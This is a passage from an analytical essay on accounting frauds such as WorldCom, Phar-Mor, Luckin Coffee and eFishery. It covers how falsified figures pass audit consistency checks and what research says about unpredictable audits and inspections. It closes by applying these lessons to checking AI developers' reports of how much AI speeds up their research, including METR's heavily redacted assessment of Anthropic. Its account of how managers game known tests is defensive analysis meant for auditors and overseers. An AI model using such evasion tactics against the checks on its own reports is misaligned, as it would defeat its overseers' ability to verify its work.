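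FTI's draft could not explain how the accounts had passed the audits, because FTI still lacked some bank statements and had not yet spoken to the auditors or seen their papers. PricewaterhouseCoopers and Grant Thornton had both audited the company. Investors had also made their own checks, which included questioning the company's business contacts and holding exit interviews with staff.

One of the investors, the Malaysian state pension fund KWAP, put in about $40 million. Malaysia's finance ministry said the fund had lost the money despite "rigorous due diligence", according to the South China Morning Post's *Malaysia’s US$47 million investment in Indonesian start-up revealed as fraud* (2026). In July 2026, the country's anti-corruption agency began investigating the loss.

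### The missing feeders

eFishery claimed that its customers were using more than 400,000 feeders. FTI's first estimate was about 24,000. It later lowered this to 6,300, of which only 600 were still sending data, according to TechNode Global.

An investor could have discovered this by checking a few feeders. If someone had picked five at random from a complete list of 400,000 and travelled to the farms, the chance of finding all five would have been less than one in a million, even if 24,000 of them were real. But the company would have had to supply the list, and it could have steered visitors to farms with working machines, much as Phar-Mor filled the shelves of the four stores its auditor planned to visit.

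### Huzaifah's account and the verdict

About a year before his sentencing, Huzaifah told Bloomberg in detail how he had falsified the accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Malaysia investigates state pension’s failed eFishery investment* (2026). He said he had manipulated the reports for years to keep the company from collapsing (SeafoodSource's *eFishery founder sentenced to nine years in jail*). At his trial, however, he called the matter "administrative errors" and said he was willing to answer for them in a civil case.

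Police had detained Huzaifah and two other former executives on 31 July 2025. On 29 April 2026 a court in Bandung convicted Huzaifah of embezzlement and money laundering and sentenced him to nine years in prison and a fine of 1 billion rupiah, about $58,000. Prosecutors had asked for ten years. His admission makes it hard to doubt that the accounts were false, but the conviction does not confirm FTI's revenue estimates.

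### What a count costs and what it can miss

Observing stores takes much longer than calculating ratios from published accounts, which an analyst can do in an afternoon. The Luckin researchers tried to observe 1,832 store-days averaging 11.5 hours each, or about 21,000 hours. At an assumed $10 an hour, wages would cost about $210,000, not including the time to check the video, and an audit firm would probably pay more.

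An auditor could have detected the inflated sales with far fewer visits. At 1.14 items per order, Luckin's claimed 444 items per store per day meant about 389 orders, but the observers counted 230. If daily orders per store had a standard deviation of 200, a random sample of 50 store-days would estimate the average with a standard error of about 28 orders, small enough to make the gap obvious. Those 50 days would take 575 hours of observation and cost less than $6,000 in wages, plus travel. The anonymous researchers needed a larger sample because they had to persuade strangers who could not check the company's records.

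Those records would also let an auditor compare a shop's video with its recorded orders for the same day, which would remove most of the variation between shops. But if headquarters had added the false sales centrally, every shop's record might match its video, so the auditor would also have to add up the shops' records and compare the total with reported revenue.

Counting is still too expensive to use everywhere, and many businesses have little to count. A count also provides little evidence about earlier periods unless someone has kept the video. The number of machines or customers may not track revenue closely either. eFishery's reported revenue was nearly five times FTI's estimate, while its claimed number of feeders was more than 60 times the later estimate. An investor who scaled revenue down in line with the feeders would have greatly overestimated the size of the fraud.

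Observers in a shop can't tell who is really paying, either. If Luckin's related parties had given their vouchers away, the observers would have counted real customers, even if Luckin had supplied the money for their coffee.

Some of the purchases and sales eFishery recorded were real but were not its own. According to International Finance, the company offered farmers 2 to 3 percent to move their existing feed purchases and fish sales onto its books. A visitor to those farms could have weighed the fish, counted the sacks of feed and matched both to the invoices. To find the problem, the visitor would have had to ask the farmers about their buyers before eFishery arrived, and whether anything except the paperwork had changed since.

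## What the frauds had in common and what exposed them

In three of the eight frauds, someone found the false figures by comparing records. The other five came out because insiders talked, though at Phar-Mor they talked only after a cheque reached the wrong person.

| Company | Relations that held | What managers controlled | Relation that failed | What exposed the fraud | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
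| WorldCom | Line costs to revenue | Ledger entries, budgets, asset register | Published capital spending to the operations staff's own figures | Internal auditors | 3 years |
| Equity Funding | Expenses, reserves, lapses and deaths to premiums | Policy files, loan ledger, auditors' letters | Total loans to individual loans | A fired officer | 9 years |
| Phar-Mor | Cost of goods to sales | The value placed on stock | Stock in the books to stock in the stores | A cheque, then finance staff | About 5 years |
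| HealthSouth | Profits to forecasts, assets to profits | Billing adjustments, asset lists, invoices | Equipment in the books to equipment in the clinics | A finance chief | 6 to 7 years |
| Satyam | Receivables to sales, interest to cash | Invoices, bank statements, letters to and from banks | Cash in the books to cash at the banks | The chairman's confession | Several years |
| Wirecard | Partners' statements to transactions | Transaction records, and documents from partners and trustees | Cash in the books to cash at the banks | The banks' replies to the auditor | At least 4 years |
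| Luckin Coffee | Sales to the operations database | The database, bank records, expenses | Reported orders to customers in the shops | A count of customers | 10 months |
| eFishery | Costs to sales | A second set of accounts | Claimed feeders to working feeders | A whistleblower | 6 years |

In most of these cases, the failing relation had been there for years, but the auditors were mainly testing relations between figures that managers could change.

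### Why false figures can pass every test

If an honest company and a dishonest one give an auditor identical figures, every ratio, trend and digit test will produce the same result for both. A dishonest manager can therefore pass all the tests by reporting what a slightly larger or more profitable honest company would report. More tests on the same figures won't help, because any test that rejected the false accounts would also reject the honest company's.

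To pass the consistency checks, a manager committing fraud must control every figure that the auditor tests. This is much easier if the manager knows the tests in advance. Ten series of figures form 45 pairs, and a manager who doesn't know which pairs the auditor will compare has to make all of them plausible. If the manager knows that the auditor always checks the same five pairs, the other 40 can be implausible.

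The simplest way to keep false accounts consistent is to multiply every figure by the same number, which leaves the ratios and the pattern of first digits unchanged. For example, the managers of an imaginary wholesaler might multiply every figure in its accounts by 1.5.

| | Real | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $80 million | $120 million |
| Cost of goods sold | $60 million | $90 million |
| Stock at year-end | $15 million | $22.5 million |
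| Owed by customers at year-end | $8 million | $12 million |
| Cost of goods as a share of sales | 75% | 75% |
| Stock as a share of cost of goods | 25% | 25% |
| Owed by customers as a share of sales | 10% | 10% |
| Tonnes delivered, from the haulier's records | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Sales per tonne | $2,000 | $3,000 |

An auditor who has only the company's figures sees nothing wrong. But an independent haulier delivers all the goods and keeps its own records. If those records show 40,000 tonnes and customers confirm that they pay $2,000 a tonne, the deliveries account for $80 million of the reported $120 million in sales, and no goods were delivered for the other $40 million.

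The managers could reply that some customers collect their own goods, or that a second haulier delivers the rest. The auditor can check either claim with those customers or that haulier.

The auditor needs an outside source for the price as well as the tonnage. Comparing sales per tonne with the company's own past figures would not be enough, because the managers may have inflated those too.

### False balances build up

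Multiplying is harder to keep up from year to year, because each year starts with the balances that the company reported at the end of the last one. Suppose the wholesaler's business is steady and its accounts were honest until this year. It therefore started the year with $15 million of stock, and to report $22.5 million at the end it must claim purchases of

90 + 22.5 − 15 = $97.5 million

Its real purchases were $60 million, so this figure is 62.5 percent too high, while the others are 50 percent too high. An auditor who compared purchases with sales would see an unusual rise, though the managers could say they were stocking up for growth.

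In the first year, the books show that customers paid $116 million instead of the real $80 million, and that the company paid suppliers $97.5 million instead of the real $60 million. The books therefore show $1.5 million less cash than the company really has. From the second year on, the invented receipts exceed the invented payments by $10 million a year. By the end of the fifth year, the books show $38.5 million of cash that doesn't exist.

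False overheads would slow this growth, as false costs did at Luckin and eFishery. But under double-entry bookkeeping, false profit always leaves a false balance somewhere:

total false profit so far = overstated assets + understated debts

In the wholesaler's fifth year, the false assets total $50 million, with $7.5 million in stock, $4 million in customer debts and $38.5 million in cash.

Managers can choose which account holds the false balance, and some accounts are harder to check than others. In 1970 Equity Funding's staff invented a $2.1 million cash account at a bank the group owned, and $600,000 of investments in subsidiaries. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants found that in December they replaced both with a $2.7 million intangible asset similar to goodwill, the premium a buyer pays for a business above the value of its net assets. An auditor can ask a bank about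 cash but has nobody to ask about an intangible asset of this kind.

Managers can also write off the false balance. According to Beresford and colleagues, comments by Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, indicated he meant to include the inflated assets in a large restructuring charge later in 2002. This might well have worked, because WorldCom eventually wrote about $80 billion off the stated value of its assets, and the $3.5 billion of capitalised line costs would hardly have stood out in a charge of that size.

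A growing false balance makes a fraud harder to sustain but doesn't always end it. At Satyam it led to the failed property deal and then the confession, but Phar-Mor's fraud came out through an unrelated cheque. Equity Funding lasted longer than any of the others, even though it needed more invented policies every year.

### Accomplices and outsiders who stayed quiet

Producing each false series also takes work, and the people who do it may talk. At WorldCom, capitalising the line costs forced staff in several departments to change databases and reports by hand. They were voicing concerns to each other by the second quarter of 2001, and by the fourth quarter some were balking at making the entries.

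Yet nobody took effective action until spring 2002. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints to the human resources department about unethical accounting. The company did nothing about either, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards. Apparently no one raised an accounting concern with internal audit before April 2002. Staff feared for their jobs, especially in Mississippi, where WorldCom was one of the best-paying employers in the area. Sullivan had also given seven managers $20,000 each in late 2000, though they said he asked for nothing in return.

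If 20 people know about a fraud, and each independently has a 5 percent chance per year of reporting it to someone who will act, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 64 percent in the first year and 95 percent within three years. WorldCom's fraud lasted three years, although knowledge or suspicion of it extended well beyond a few executives. Each person's chance of reporting it was probably much lower than 5 percent, and the chances weren't independent, because the same fear kept all of them quiet.

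Some people did report problems, but the people who could have acted didn't. In 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's local auditors that headquarters had ordered the release of $33.6 million of accruals, even though the employees thought the accruals were already too low. The British auditors told their American colleagues, who apparently accepted management's explanation.

Outsiders can make the same mistake. Equity Funding borrowed about $9.1 million in 1969 and, instead of recording a debt, reduced the false loans on its books. The lender later asked why the debt was missing from the company's accounts. Staff then added it and balanced the entry with an invented loan to a company in Liechtenstein. By asking the company about a real contradiction in its accounts, the lender gave staff a chance to cover it up.

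A much larger sample also gives little support to the idea that frauds with accomplices are discovered sooner. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people, or three or more took part. The median loss rose from $55,000 with one person to $324,000 with three or more. Accomplices may make it more likely that someone talks but also help get around controls, and these effects may roughly cancel out. However, most of these cases were thefts, which need less continuing paperwork than a set of false accounts.

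### Who detects fraud

The ACFE's survey covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43 percent of them, internal audit 15 percent, and management review 13 percent. External audits revealed 3 percent at most. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

These figures don't show that external auditors are bad at finding false accounts, because about 90 percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets and only 6 percent involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which is too small to matter in a large company's accounts, so an outside auditor wouldn't normally be looking for it. The cases involving false financial statements had a median loss of $1 million and lasted a median of 24 months.

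*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) covers large companies, which makes it closer to the eight cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, including WorldCom and HealthSouth. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set off the exposure.

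Dyck and colleagues found that people outside the company's management and board, including ordinary employees, exposed 152 of the frauds.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Stock analysts, shareholders and lawyers accounted for most of the rest. The short sellers' share is uncertain because they rarely identify themselves, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company's shares had risen unusually far in the three months before the fraud came out.

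The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard also gave auditors more responsibility for looking for fraud. Their basic methods can't have changed much in so short a time, so weak incentives probably explain much of the low share before the scandals. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed.

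Incentives also seem to matter for employees. In health care, where many frauds cheat the government, whistleblowers can claim 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent elsewhere. But in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

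A tip also has to reach someone who can act on it. New York's insurance department interviewed Ronald Secrist about Equity Funding on 7 March 1973. The department's letter about the interview reached federal investigators on 30 March, according to the SEC (1973), three days after the stock exchange halted trading in the company's shares.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

The same three researchers later tried to measure undetected fraud in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*. After the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, its clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers had good reason to examine those clients closely. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003.

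They assumed that both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny had uncovered every fraud at the former Andersen clients. In that case,

share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

The result was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases. The researchers prefer an estimate of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, which combines the first two measures because new auditors were most likely to uncover those kinds of problems.

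The scrutiny probably did not uncover every fraud. If it found only 70 percent of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the share normally detected would be 0.7 × 0.33, or about 23 percent. The frauds it missed probably included coordinated fabrications, because a new auditor who receives consistent false figures has the same problem as the old one.

Andersen's clients might also have been more dishonest to begin with. The researchers found no sign of this in 1998 to 2000, but some of their evidence came from M-scores and F-scores, and WorldCom, an Andersen client, had a clean-looking M-score in the middle of its fraud. More convincing evidence comes from 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. In those years, there was no statistically significant difference in exposed misconduct between former Andersen clients and other companies.

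This study's well-known estimate that 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year covers much more than invented sales or cash. For example, it includes companies that hid price-fixing from investors. All of the cases are allegations that ended in settlements. Estimates of false accounting vary widely. Research cited in *Fraud Power Laws* puts the share of companies that misreport at 10 to 22 percent a year, while *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* puts it at 41 percent, even after excluding simple clerical errors.

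### What exposed frauds cannot show

Estimates of undetected fraud still leave out attempts that failed early. Zingales told Fortune (2023) that "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". Dyck and colleagues point out that their data also exclude frauds stopped before they became public, and the data do not measure how much fraud any safeguard prevents.

In a hypothetical group of 100 managers who want to inflate their profits, 60 give up because the auditor's monthly comparisons would show a jump. Another 20 try, but withdraw the entry when the auditor questions it. The remaining 20 publish false accounts, and about seven are eventually caught. A researcher who studied only those seven would find that the comparisons had failed every time, although they had stopped 80 of the 100 managers.

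Now suppose that the comparisons stop only 10 managers. Ninety publish false accounts, and about 30 are caught. The researcher again finds that the comparisons failed every time. The number of exposed frauds is higher, but without knowing how many managers were tempted, the researcher can't tell whether the comparisons are weak or fraud is more common.

The eight cases have the same problem, and more so because they were selected as frauds whose figures had passed consistency checks. Nobody can use them to estimate how often ratio tests catch or deter fraud. The ACFE's 43 percent is similarly limited because it is the share of detected frauds that tips revealed, not the chance that a tip will reveal any given fraud.

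These cases are also biased in the other direction, because they make coordinated fabrication look fragile when something eventually went wrong in all of them. A company whose real profits later caught up with its false ones could have removed the false balances and never appeared in any study. The cases therefore don't show that false accounts always collapse, or that keeping them consistent always becomes too difficult.

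In these cases, managers controlled the figures and often knew how the auditors would test them. The figures passed those tests for years, even when the auditor was a large firm.

Auditors' files could fill part of the gap, since they record corrections that clients made before publishing their accounts. Hylas and Ashton's 281 errors came from such records. But if an auditor questions a false entry early enough, the manager can call it a mistake and correct it, and the attempted fraud may then appear in the file as an honest error.

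## How behaviour changes when the audited party knows the tests

Phar-Mor's accountants knew which four stores the auditors would visit, and HealthSouth's knew how large an item had to be before anyone questioned it. American and international rules both require auditors to vary their work so that managers don't have this kind of knowledge.

### The rule on unpredictable audit work

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors should include "an element of unpredictability" in the procedures they choose from year to year. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) has an equivalent requirement that predates the revision. According to the IAASB (2025), the revision responds to global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

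The IAASB reasons that people inside a company who know the usual audit procedures may be better able to conceal a fraud. The table shows what auditors can vary, with examples from the two standards.

| What varies | Examples | Concealment it could have disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Visiting different locations, or arriving unannounced | Phar-Mor's fully stocked stores |
| Timing | Testing an account earlier or later than the company expects | WorldCom's transfer of false assets out of an account shortly before Andersen tested it |
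| Amounts | Testing items below the usual size, or lowering the investigation threshold | HealthSouth's small false additions |
| Methods | Checking transactions where previous audits relied on analytical review | WorldCom's steady cost ratio |

Neither standard sets a minimum. The IAASB leaves the extent to the auditor's judgement, so a firm could arguably comply by adding one store to its usual list. An unexpected comparison between two of the company's own series also reveals little if managers have inflated every series in proportion.

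### Whether auditors change their plans

Auditors often recognise that the risk of fraud is high but plan much the same audit as before. In *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009) tested two remedies by asking practising audit managers to plan the audit for a case with a high risk of fraud. Some managers used strategic reasoning, which meant considering how the client might be concealing a fraud, and some brainstormed in groups. The researchers judged the managers' plans against the changes to the standard audit plan that a panel of fraud experts had recommended for the same case.

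Strategic reasoning and discussion with colleagues each led managers to make more effective changes to their plans, but combining the two did not work significantly better than either one alone. This suggests that a firm could get much of the benefit by prompting one person to think like the client. However, the experiment measured how well the plans matched the experts' advice and did not test whether they would have caught a fraud.

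Other experiments suggest that auditors find it easier to do more of a test than to choose a different one. Glover, Prawitt and colleagues (2003) found that auditors became more likely to extend their tests in response to higher fraud risk after a new American standard required a separate assessment of that risk. They found no evidence that auditors changed the kind of test. In an experiment with 76 experienced auditors, Mock, Srivastava and Wright (2017) found that a formal risk model helped the auditors distinguish high fraud risk from low, but not plan more effective procedures. Emory Business reports that Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous found that audit seniors, who are fairly junior despite the title, wrote worse plans when the fraud risk was higher. The seniors had apparently learned to respond to risk with larger samples.

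Enlarging a sample does little to expose fraud if the manager knows in advance what it will include. Phar-Mor learned beforehand which four stores its auditors would check and stocked them, and it could have done the same with eight.

Some evidence from real audits suggests that better planning leads to different tests. Joe Brazel and his co-authors found that teams with high-quality brainstorming used techniques such as surprise inventory checks, according to NC State (2010). Those teams may also have been more capable to begin with.

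These studies examined only auditors' behaviour. In *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, Bowlin (2011) had participants play a simplified audit game as either auditors, who divided limited resources among several accounts, or managers, who could misstate those accounts. Some accounts were more likely than others to contain a misstatement for reasons unrelated to the manager's strategy.

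In Bowlin's study, auditors concentrated on the high-risk accounts, as modern audit practice encourages, and managers responded by misstating the apparently low-risk ones more often. Bowlin then asked some auditors to predict what the managers expected of them and how the managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. In *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, the thesis version of the study, nearly all of the extra effort went to those accounts.

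Suppose an auditor has ten hours, and each hour spent on an account adds 8 percentage points to the chance of detecting a false entry in it. If the auditor spends nine hours on customer debts and one on prepaid rent, the chance of detection is 72 percent for the debts and 8 percent for the rent. A manager who knows this and can falsify either account will choose the rent. Spending five hours on each would make the chance 40 percent for both, but the auditor would then find fewer honest mistakes in the customer debts, where most of them occur.

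### Okat's model of learning from audits

Managers also learn from being audited. Okat (2016), *Deterring fraud by looking away*, models repeated audits of the same people. Every audit method has weaknesses, and people audited repeatedly with the same method may learn to exploit them.

An audit may catch a fraud this year, but it also shows the manager how the method works, which makes later audits less effective. The auditor can slow this learning by choosing methods at random. In the extreme case, the auditor deters more fraud by refusing to audit, even when an audit would cost nothing.

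An example shows how that last result can happen. Suppose a manager would gain $1 million from a fraud and lose $10 million if the auditor caught it. Fraud then pays only if the chance of detection is below 10 percent. The auditor's method has a 60 percent chance of detecting fraud at a company that has never seen the method, and each use halves that chance, to 30 percent, then 15, then 7.5. An auditor who uses it every year deters the manager for the first three years.

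If the auditor secretly flips a coin each year and skips the audit on tails, the chance of detection halves. The manager then faces a 30 percent chance at the start, 15 percent after one audit and 7.5 percent after two. Fraud becomes profitable after two audits instead of three, but two audits take four years on average.

The auditor does better with another method. The last two rows of the table assume that this method is as effective as the first and that experience of one doesn't help the manager against the other.

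| Auditor's policy | Average years before fraud pays |
|---|---|
| One method every year | 3 |
| One method on a coin flip, otherwise no audit | 4 |
| Two methods in strict alternation | 6 |
| One of two methods every year, chosen by coin flip | 6.5 |

Most of the gain here comes from having two methods, and hiding the order adds only half a year. Secrecy would matter more if the manager had to prepare for a particular test, as Phar-Mor's managers did.

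Some tests lose barely any of their effect when a company knows about them, while others lose it faster. A company that has watched an auditor write directly to its bank ten times still can't make the bank confirm money that isn't there unless someone at the bank helps. For tests that do lose their effect, the auditor can leave one out in some years and bring it back without warning, even though listed companies must be audited every year.

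### Inspections of Chile's fish markets

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a threatened fish, every September while it reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) used the 2015 ban to test how the timing of inspections affects illegal sales. Fish vendors there travel in groups, called circuits, to different street markets on different days of the week. The trial covered 106 circuits with 280 markets.

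Government inspectors visited 83 of the circuits, chosen at random. They could confiscate illegal hake and fine a vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. In 39 circuits they followed a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine. In the other 44, the researchers changed the days at random but kept the number of visits per week the same. The researchers also varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. To measure the effect, mystery shoppers tried to buy hake on about 900 visits to stalls.

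| Inspections | Circuits | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | −6.0 points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | 44 | −19.2 points | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | 34 | −7.0 points | 9.5 |
| Once a week | 49 | −16.2 points | 9.0 |

These effects are on top of a 36-point fall in the control group over the same period. Unpredictable inspections had a significantly larger effect than predictable ones (p = 0.036), although the size of the effect is uncertain. The difference between inspection frequencies could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.28). About half of the inspected circuits also received a campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake, but the researchers found no sign that it changed the effect of the inspections.

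Some vendors kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban, because inspectors were lenient about frozen fish. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. The shoppers saw neither trick in control markets far from any inspected circuit.

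Vendors also sold more hake in the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors didn't visit. This helps explain why regular schedules worked so poorly, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the inspectors, not the researchers, chose which market to visit within a circuit.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the adaptation with a model related to Okat's. A vendor who hides the fish can expect

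gain = *v* − *θΩ*(1 − *g*) − *c*

where *v* is the profit from selling hake, *θ* the vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection, *Ω* the fine, *g* the chance that hiding works, and *c* its cost. Each visit raises *θ*, which discourages selling, but also teaches the vendor how inspectors search, which raises *g*.

In the simulations, the fine is 18, the average profit is 1 and hiding costs 0.1. A vendor with the average profit who sells openly stops when the chance of an inspection exceeds 5.6 percent. If the vendor hides and hiding works 70 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 16.7 percent. Frequent visits in the simulations might backfire for a while because vendors learn to hide sooner, but they deter more in the long run because hiding never works perfectly. The trial lasted only a month, so it could not test this.

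Moving hake to an unwatched market is like moving a false entry to a store the auditor won't visit. But picking the right account may not reveal a fraud the way opening the right cooler reveals the fish, because the auditor may see only a forged invoice. Unpredictable inspections also cost more because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a case closer to accounting, from research on Ecuador by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal. When the tax authority obtained better information about companies' revenue, the companies raised their reported costs, which the authority could not check as well as revenue, and their total tax payments stayed the same.

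### The case for publishing the tests

One drawback of secrecy is that a test can't deter a manager who has never heard of it. In a study by Sealy and Simon, managers saw fraud as riskier when auditors signalled that they were thinking strategically about fraud, and as less risky when auditors repeated last year's steps, according to Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025). The signal should therefore lead to fewer frauds. However, the frauds that managers still commit become harder to detect, according to the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*.

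Published tests also make results comparable. An investor can rank thousands of companies by M-score because the formula is the same for all of them. If every auditor used a different private formula, a high score at one company would be little help in judging its risk relative to another. Changing the formula each year would make it similarly hard to compare a single company's scores over time.

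It is also fairer to judge a company by requirements it could have read beforehand. An honest company needs to know which records to keep, and an auditor with secret criteria could ask more of one client than another without having to explain why. Surprise visits also burden honest companies, since a shop with no warning can't bring in extra staff for a stock count.

Publication also helps outsiders hold auditors and regulators to account. When the PCAOB amended its rules on technology in audits, it set out the purpose and legal basis of the changes in the Federal Register (2024). Critics can object to a published rule, as the Center for Audit Quality did to the proposed ban on circular expectations. Courts can also judge an audit against published standards, as the jury in the Phar-Mor case did with Coopers & Lybrand's work.

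### A published method with an undisclosed sample

Regulators can publish a standard without the auditor having to disclose the sample. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains how auditors should plan a sample, carry out the work and evaluate the results, but not which invoices they will pick. Phar-Mor could have known that auditors visit stores, and even how many, without knowing which ones to prepare.

The PCAOB has used the same approach on audit firms. The firms know that it inspects their work and which standards apply, and they could try to guess which audits it would consider risky. CFO reported that Jeanette Franzel, then a board member, said the PCAOB had added some randomly selected audits to its inspections.

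Random selection can also make a known threshold less useful to a fraudster. Imagine an auditor who announces that they will check every item above $5,000 and 60 random items below it. If 5 percent of the smaller items are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent

Knowing the method doesn't help the manager avoid the sample. The manager can lower the risk by inventing fewer items. If only 0.5 percent are false, the chance that the sample includes one drops to 26 percent, but this also limits the size of the fraud unless each false item is larger. The auditor must still be able to recognise a false item in the sample.

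A random draw can become predictable over time. A World Bank blog post describes how officials in the Indian state of Jharkhand scheduled audits of a public jobs programme at random but without replacement, so local officials could see who was still waiting. If auditors visit a third of the offices each year, an office's chance of an audit is 33 percent in the first year. For an office not yet audited, the chance rises to 50 percent in the second year and 100 percent in the third. An office that has had its audit knows it won't face another until the cycle ends. Drawing from the full list every year would keep the chance at 33 percent for every office, though some would go many years without an audit.

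If the auditor records the selection method and the chosen items before contacting the company, an inspector can later check that the auditor didn't drop an awkward one. But the sample has to stay secret until the auditor can collect the evidence. At Equity Funding, keeping it secret until the auditors asked for the files was not enough, because staff then forged them.

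## What this means for AI developers who report how far AI speeds up their research

Companies that train large AI models increasingly use them in their own research. AI research acceleration is how much faster a developer's research moves because AI systems do part of it. Safety researchers want to know the figure because faster research leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model, while investors think it may show which company is leading. Developers supply most of the data used to estimate it.

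The managers in the eight frauds also supplied most of the data that outsiders used to check their figures. But there is no public evidence that any AI developer has fabricated figures on the speed of its research. The documented problems are weak surveys, a counting mistake, wide margins of error and evidence that the public can't see. The frauds are relevant because they show which checks would still work if a developer falsified its figures.

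### What developers can report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much of AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee it. Five of the metrics resemble the operating data that auditors compare with revenue.

| Metric | Possible sign of more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount of AI researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | Tighter funding or a change of strategy |
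| How the developer divides its computing power | More of it runs models for the developer's own staff | Newer models that cost more to run |
| Capital share: computing costs as a share of AI research spending | A rising share | More expensive chips or larger training runs |
| Researchers' time, logged by software | More hours directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Staff surveys | Larger self-reported gains in speed | The novelty of the tools |

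Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive. A developer's research headcount could therefore rise while AI takes over more of the work.

Surveys are the easiest of the five to run, but their results are hard to interpret. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the February risk report of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR thought the staff survey used to support this claim provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

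According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, raised a more basic issue about a survey of Anthropic's staff. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

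### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside check so far at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

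METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
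| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, which matters a great deal. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the lower figure the misleading one.

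METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

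METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

### Two versions of the August report

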